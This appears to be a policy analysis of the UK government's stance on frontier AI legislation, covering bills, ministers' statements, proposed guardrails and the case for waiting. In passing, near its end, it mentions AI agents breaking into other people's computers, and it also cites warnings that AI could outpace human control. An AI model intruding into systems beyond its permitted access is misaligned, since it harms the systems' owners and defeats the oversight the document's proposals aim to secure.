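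Parliament can move much faster in an emergency. On Saturday 12 April 2025, Reynolds, who was also business secretary then, introduced a Bill to stop the closure of the blast furnaces at Scunthorpe, and it became law the same day. That Act gave ministers a few powers over steelworks in England. Parliament could pass a short Act in the same way to let ministers make temporary orders against a dangerous model, but the rest of the committee's proposals need more scrutiny than a one-day Bill gets.

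Parliament could also amend a Bill already before it. The Commons carried over the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill from the last session, and in May an MP asked whether ministers would change it to deal with AI, according to Westminster Brief. The government plans an amendment, but Self (2026) reports in *Burnham* that it would only commit ministers to reviewing whether the new rules should cover government services. Peers could try to add a reporting duty for AI developers, but amendments must fall within a Bill's scope. This Bill is about network and information systems, so the duty might cover little beyond break-ins to those systems.

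### Earlier attempts

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. By March 2025 there was still no Bill, and Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons science committee, warned that the delay might reflect a wish to align with the Trump administration (Jackson, 2025, *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*). She was inferring the government's motive, not reporting what ministers had decided.

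Ministers continued to promise a law. According to Westminster Brief, an MP asked on 30 June 2025 whether the government would require AI companies to have models tested before deployment, and Feryal Clark, then a technology minister, answered on 8 July that the government "will bring forward AI legislation" to meet the manifesto commitment. The Tony Blair Institute also said the government was drafting a Bill on the public-safety risks of frontier AI.

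The King's Speech of May 2026 contained no such Bill. In the Lords on 4 June, the Labour peer Lord Watson asked why ministers had "dropped" the policy in favour of regulating AI at the point of use, which he called a weaker approach (Hansard, 2026). Burnham therefore inherited a promise that his party had already stopped acting on, and he has neither renewed nor formally withdrawn it.

Backbenchers have proposed their own AI bills. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, introduced an Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill in November 2023. It would have created a new AI authority and required companies to appoint an officer responsible for their use of AI. The Lords passed it in May 2024, but it lapsed within weeks when the general election was called. Holmes introduced it again in March 2025, and it lapsed again when the parliamentary session ended. Lord Tarassenko, an independent peer, proposed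 a narrower Bill to make AISI a statutory body, because a future government could otherwise repurpose or close it overnight. His Bill was not drawn in the ballot that decides which private members' bills get priority.

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Bill on 8 September 2026. It would prohibit developing, deploying or operating superintelligent systems, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). This wording closely matches the opening of ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a model text that also provides for monitoring and control powers. On 11 September, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, asked Burnham to support Sobel's Bill and to seek an international agreement through the G20. The government replied that the Bill was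 not the right approach.

The signatories came from several parties but made up only about one in twenty members of the two Houses. Sobel also used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech for a new law but gives the Bill no protected time afterwards. MPs mostly use such Bills to put an idea on record. The Commons listed the Bill's second reading for Friday 13 November. On Fridays set aside for backbenchers' Bills, those that won a place in the ballot go first, and a single MP can shout "object" to block any Bill the House does not reach.

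### What ministers have said since September

The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, left open whether the government would introduce a Bill or take any new action. Byrne had written on 16 September about the government's approach to regulation, after suggestions that Narayan had sent Cabinet colleagues a letter on the subject. In a reply dated 23 September, Narayan (2026) denied sending such a letter. He enclosed an article he had written for The Times as a statement of the government's approach, and told Byrne that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

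Burnham spoke more strongly about the danger than about the remedy. When Byrne questioned him at the Liaison Committee on 30 November, he said that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyber-attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. He gave no totals, and some of the rise may come from victims getting better at spotting AI. He then set out four principles, which the Prime Minister's Office calls guardrails and wants other countries to agree to. He also wrote to the committee that evening (Burnham, 2026, *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI*).

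| Guardrail | What it would involve | Nearest gaps in the committee's list |
|---|---|---|
| Control | AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in | IV (containment) and VII (power to stop) |
| Transparency | Developers tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly | VI (incident reporting) |
| Independent verification | Outside experts check how developers manage risks, perhaps from inside the labs | III (verification) and part of II (access) |
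| AI for good | Developers build for uses such as science and medicine, and keep models away from bad actors | Part of VIII (irreversible release) |

Byrne told the prime minister that the four principles "echo a lot of" those in the committee's report. They do, although the report also covers liability and whistleblowers, which the four principles do not. But the committee wants powers to compel companies, whereas Burnham has asked them to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with evaluation. The Prime Minister's Office listed domestic measures on the same day, including the cyber Bill, a National Cyber Action Plan due on 9 December and £500 million from the Budget for AI testing and cyber defence, but the list did not include a frontier AI Bill.

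In his BBC interview on 6 December, Jonathan Reynolds more directly rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of advanced models, as Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports. He did so arguing that companies develop most of these models in the United States and China. A headline in Constantin quotes him as calling such a law "not something any one country could pass".

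This is the closest a minister has come to answering the committee on its Bill, and the answer rejects one of the Bill's central parts. The government's position may still change, because the Cabinet Office, not Reynolds's department, is responsible for AI strategy. But ministers are supposed to defend a common position in public, so Burnham would have to overrule a senior colleague to promise compulsory testing in January. A reply that welcomed the committee's aims, pointed to the G20 and kept legislation "under consideration" would fit everything ministers have said since September.

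### The Manchester Compact and the convention

The government prefers to act through the G20. Britain takes over the presidency at the summit in Miami in mid-December 2026, and AISI is due to publish details of new international technical standards before then. Burnham wants leaders to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI at their summit in November 2027, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Judging by the prime minister's first four months, Barker (2026) thinks that timetable could shift dramatically, in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* Diplomatic work has already begun in the G7, whose foreign ministers discussed AI safety risks and approaches to governance on 9 and 10 November, as Reed and Elmore record.

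The committee also wants to use the presidency, but to pursue a convention. A convention is normally a treaty that binds the states that ratify it, while a compact is often a non-binding political statement. Burnham has not said whether his compact would be binding. The committee called for evidence on a convention and reportedly gave ministers three months, until 18 February 2027, to state their aims. Their answer should show whether they are seeking a treaty. The Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights took about two years to negotiate, so securing a new one within the presidency would be quick even with willing partners.

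The United States is the most important partner, but it is not clearly willing. Donald Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". The G20 works by consensus, so the United States, China or Russia could block a compact or reduce it to generalities. Britain's best asset is expertise. ABC News puts the budget of AISI's American counterpart at about $10 million a year, an eighth of AISI's. Other governments may accept technical standards from a body that has tested the models, even if they will not accept limits on their own companies.

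#### Law first or agreement first?

Reaching an international agreement first would spare Britain the risk of acting alone. If every large economy asked for the same tests, a developer would gain nothing by avoiding Britain, and British rules would not need rewriting to match a later treaty. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, set a precedent by signing a declaration at Bletchley Park in 2023. But the declaration created no duties for companies, and three years later AISI still needs companies' consent to access their models.

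An international agreement would also not remove the need for a British Act, because a treaty does not change UK law by itself. If Burnham secured a convention that required developers to report incidents, Parliament would still have to legislate before a regulator could fine a developer for failing to report. Ministers who wait for the G20 are therefore postponing most of the work of a Bill, which will be just as hard to draft afterwards.

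Britain has legislated ahead of other countries before. The Climate Change Act 2008 set binding national emissions targets seven years before the Paris Agreement, and several countries later passed similar laws. The parallel is imperfect because Britain could cut its emissions on its own, whereas most frontier models are developed abroad.

The timing makes the choice less stark than ministers suggest, because even a fast Bill would bind nobody until about three months after the Manchester summit. The practical decision is whether Burnham arrives there with a Bill before Parliament or with nothing in writing. A draft Bill published in spring 2027 seems the best compromise. It would show other governments what the guardrails mean in legal terms, and ministers could still change it to match what the leaders agreed. Lord McNally, a Liberal Democrat peer, proposed in June that a committee of both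 Houses should take evidence on such a draft. If the summit failed, ministers would then have a tested Bill ready to introduce and would not have to start again in 2028.

### Developers, campaigners and the other parties

Most of the public positions on a British AI law predate the committee's report, so they don't show what people think of its ten gaps. Byrne asked Burnham whether the labs would "roll with" the principles, and pointed to Anthropic's redactions of METR's evidence. Burnham replied on 30 November that leading labs, including Anthropic, had said intervention was needed, and that "even they are becoming worried" about the acceleration. But the labs may want that intervention to come from Washington or the G20.

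Campaigners disagree about how far a law should go. ControlAI wants to ban superintelligence outright, and Watson told peers that more than 100 parliamentarians had joined its campaign for binding rules on the most powerful models. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of data and AI, is more concerned with AI already in use. Holmes quoted its description of the government's approach as "increasingly out of step with public attitudes".

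News publishers have their own reason to want legislation. Lord Black, who chairs their trade body, the News Media Association, told peers that legislation was "long overdue". He spent much of his speech on copyright and on companies that copy articles without consent. A frontier safety Bill would not cover these issues, and adding copyright to win publishers' support would also attract many more opponents.

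Conservatives disagree about how, and whether, to legislate on AI. In the June debate, Holmes asked for a Bill covering every sector. Lord Harper, a former cabinet minister, wanted a short Bill requiring existing regulators to apply common principles, and opposed a single AI regulator. Baroness Harding wanted a commission before any law, and Lord Young argued against any more regulation. Labour's Baroness Alexander said Rishi Sunak had recently advised caution about Britain moving first.

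Ministers do not need opposition votes to pass a Bill, but they might still want opposition support because some of the duties could start only after the next election. Harper's short Bill would be the easiest for the parties to agree on, but existing regulators have no remit over the training of a frontier model, and the Tony Blair Institute found that many lack both the technical expertise and the powers.

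### The case for waiting

#### Britain could lose access to the best models

Reynolds's main objection is serious because Britain has chosen to depend on foreign models. In evidence published by the House of Commons in July, the government said it was not trying to spend a huge amount of public money on its own frontier language model. It preferred fields such as computer vision and drug discovery. British companies in those fields would still suffer if their staff had to use a year-old chatbot.

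Yet Britain's access to leading models was already insecure without a British law. The American government cut foreigners off from Anthropic's best models in June, and the White House tried to push AISI to the back of the queue for access in September. Black also gave a counter-example to the idea that large companies leave when a country regulates them. After the British competition authority imposed conduct requirements on Google's search business, Google announced that it would give publishers worldwide more control. However, a company with an established product in Britain is less free to leave than one deciding where to launch a new model first.

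Britain has less leverage than the EU, whose economy is about five times as large. Developers will tolerate less paperwork to keep the British market than to keep the European one. The easiest way to avoid driving them away is to accept existing documents where they will do. A company that already sends a model report to Brussels could send the same report to London. The Bill could then limit new requirements to the areas where European and Californian law are weakest.

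#### Regulation would drive away investment

Young told peers that AI is one of the few British sectors still growing, and that Britain ranks third in the world. He expected heavy rules to put Britain at a disadvantage and to favour established companies, which can afford compliance departments, over new ones. His point about new companies is the stronger one, but it applies mainly to a law covering all AI. The committee's proposals are mostly about frontier models, which very few companies can afford to train. The law might still affect a start-up if its supplier raised prices to cover the cost of complying.

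Nobody in the June debate put a figure on the investment at stake. Holmes, who opened the debate, cited telecoms, a British industry that he thinks regulation helped to grow. His example shows that regulation and growth can go together, but telecoms companies need local cables and masts, while AI companies can serve British customers from abroad.

#### Washington would retaliate

The United States has put pressure on Britain through trade as well as social media posts. In December 2025 it suspended a technology agreement with Britain during a wider trade dispute. Its complaints included Britain's tax on large digital companies, and it could respond in the same way to a duty that fell almost entirely on American developers. Britain has made concessions on AI before. In February 2025 it joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris AI summit declaration, although ministers gave their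 own reasons.

Supporters of a Bill can answer that California, New York and Illinois already regulate the same companies, so Britain would not be the first. That may not persuade the White House, because Trump signed an order in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court. A better defence is to apply the same conditions to Chinese models offered in Britain, which Washington would have reason to welcome. Neither answer removes the risk, so ministers would have to decide how much trade friction the extra safety is worth. Reynolds, as trade minister, would be among the first to deal with that friction.

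#### The rules would soon be out of date

Harper warned against repeating the Online Safety Act, with Parliament "still talking about the legislation in seven years' time". Tarassenko suggested the usual remedy, flexible powers. Ministers would act on AISI's expert advice through "Henry VIII powers", which allow them to change an Act of Parliament by regulations. This would keep the law current, but it would let a minister who disliked the rules weaken them with much less scrutiny than a new Bill would get. Parliament could allow ministers to add models or tighten duties by regulations, but require a new Act to remove either.

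Any Act will contain mistakes that nobody can foresee in 2027. A clause ending the Act after, say, four years unless Parliament renews it would force MPs to correct them, but a hostile or distracted government could let the law expire.

#### Companies already have reason to be careful

Young also argued that developers have a commercial interest in safety, and gave the example of Anthropic referring its Mythos model to AISI for testing. This was a fair point when he spoke in June, but in September, according to press reports, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without AISI's tests. Commercial interest is therefore a weak substitute for a legal duty, even if it works most of the time.

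#### Parliament should think first

Harding objects to haste. She wants a commission like the one the philosopher Mary Warnock led on human embryology in the 1980s, followed by the usual consultation papers, so that the public can debate the moral questions before Parliament votes. The Warnock committee produced a lasting settlement, with a specialist regulator that still exists. The committee started work in 1982 and reported in 1984, and the Act followed in 1990. At the same pace, a commission appointed in January 2027 would lead to a law in 2035.

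Self reports that AISI's directors have told Burnham there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) adds that the directors see "significant limitations" in today's methods. They also warned that clear proof of a sharp acceleration "may only become available once it is already under way". Progress could be slower than they fear, but a government that waits for proof could then need another year or more to pass a law.

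The objections to legislating quickly are also stronger for some of the ten gaps than for others. A commission is worthwhile for deciding whether anyone should be allowed to build a superintelligent system. Parliament does not need one to require companies to tell the authorities when their AI agents have broken into someone else's computers, and it could pass that duty while the commission was still taking evidence.
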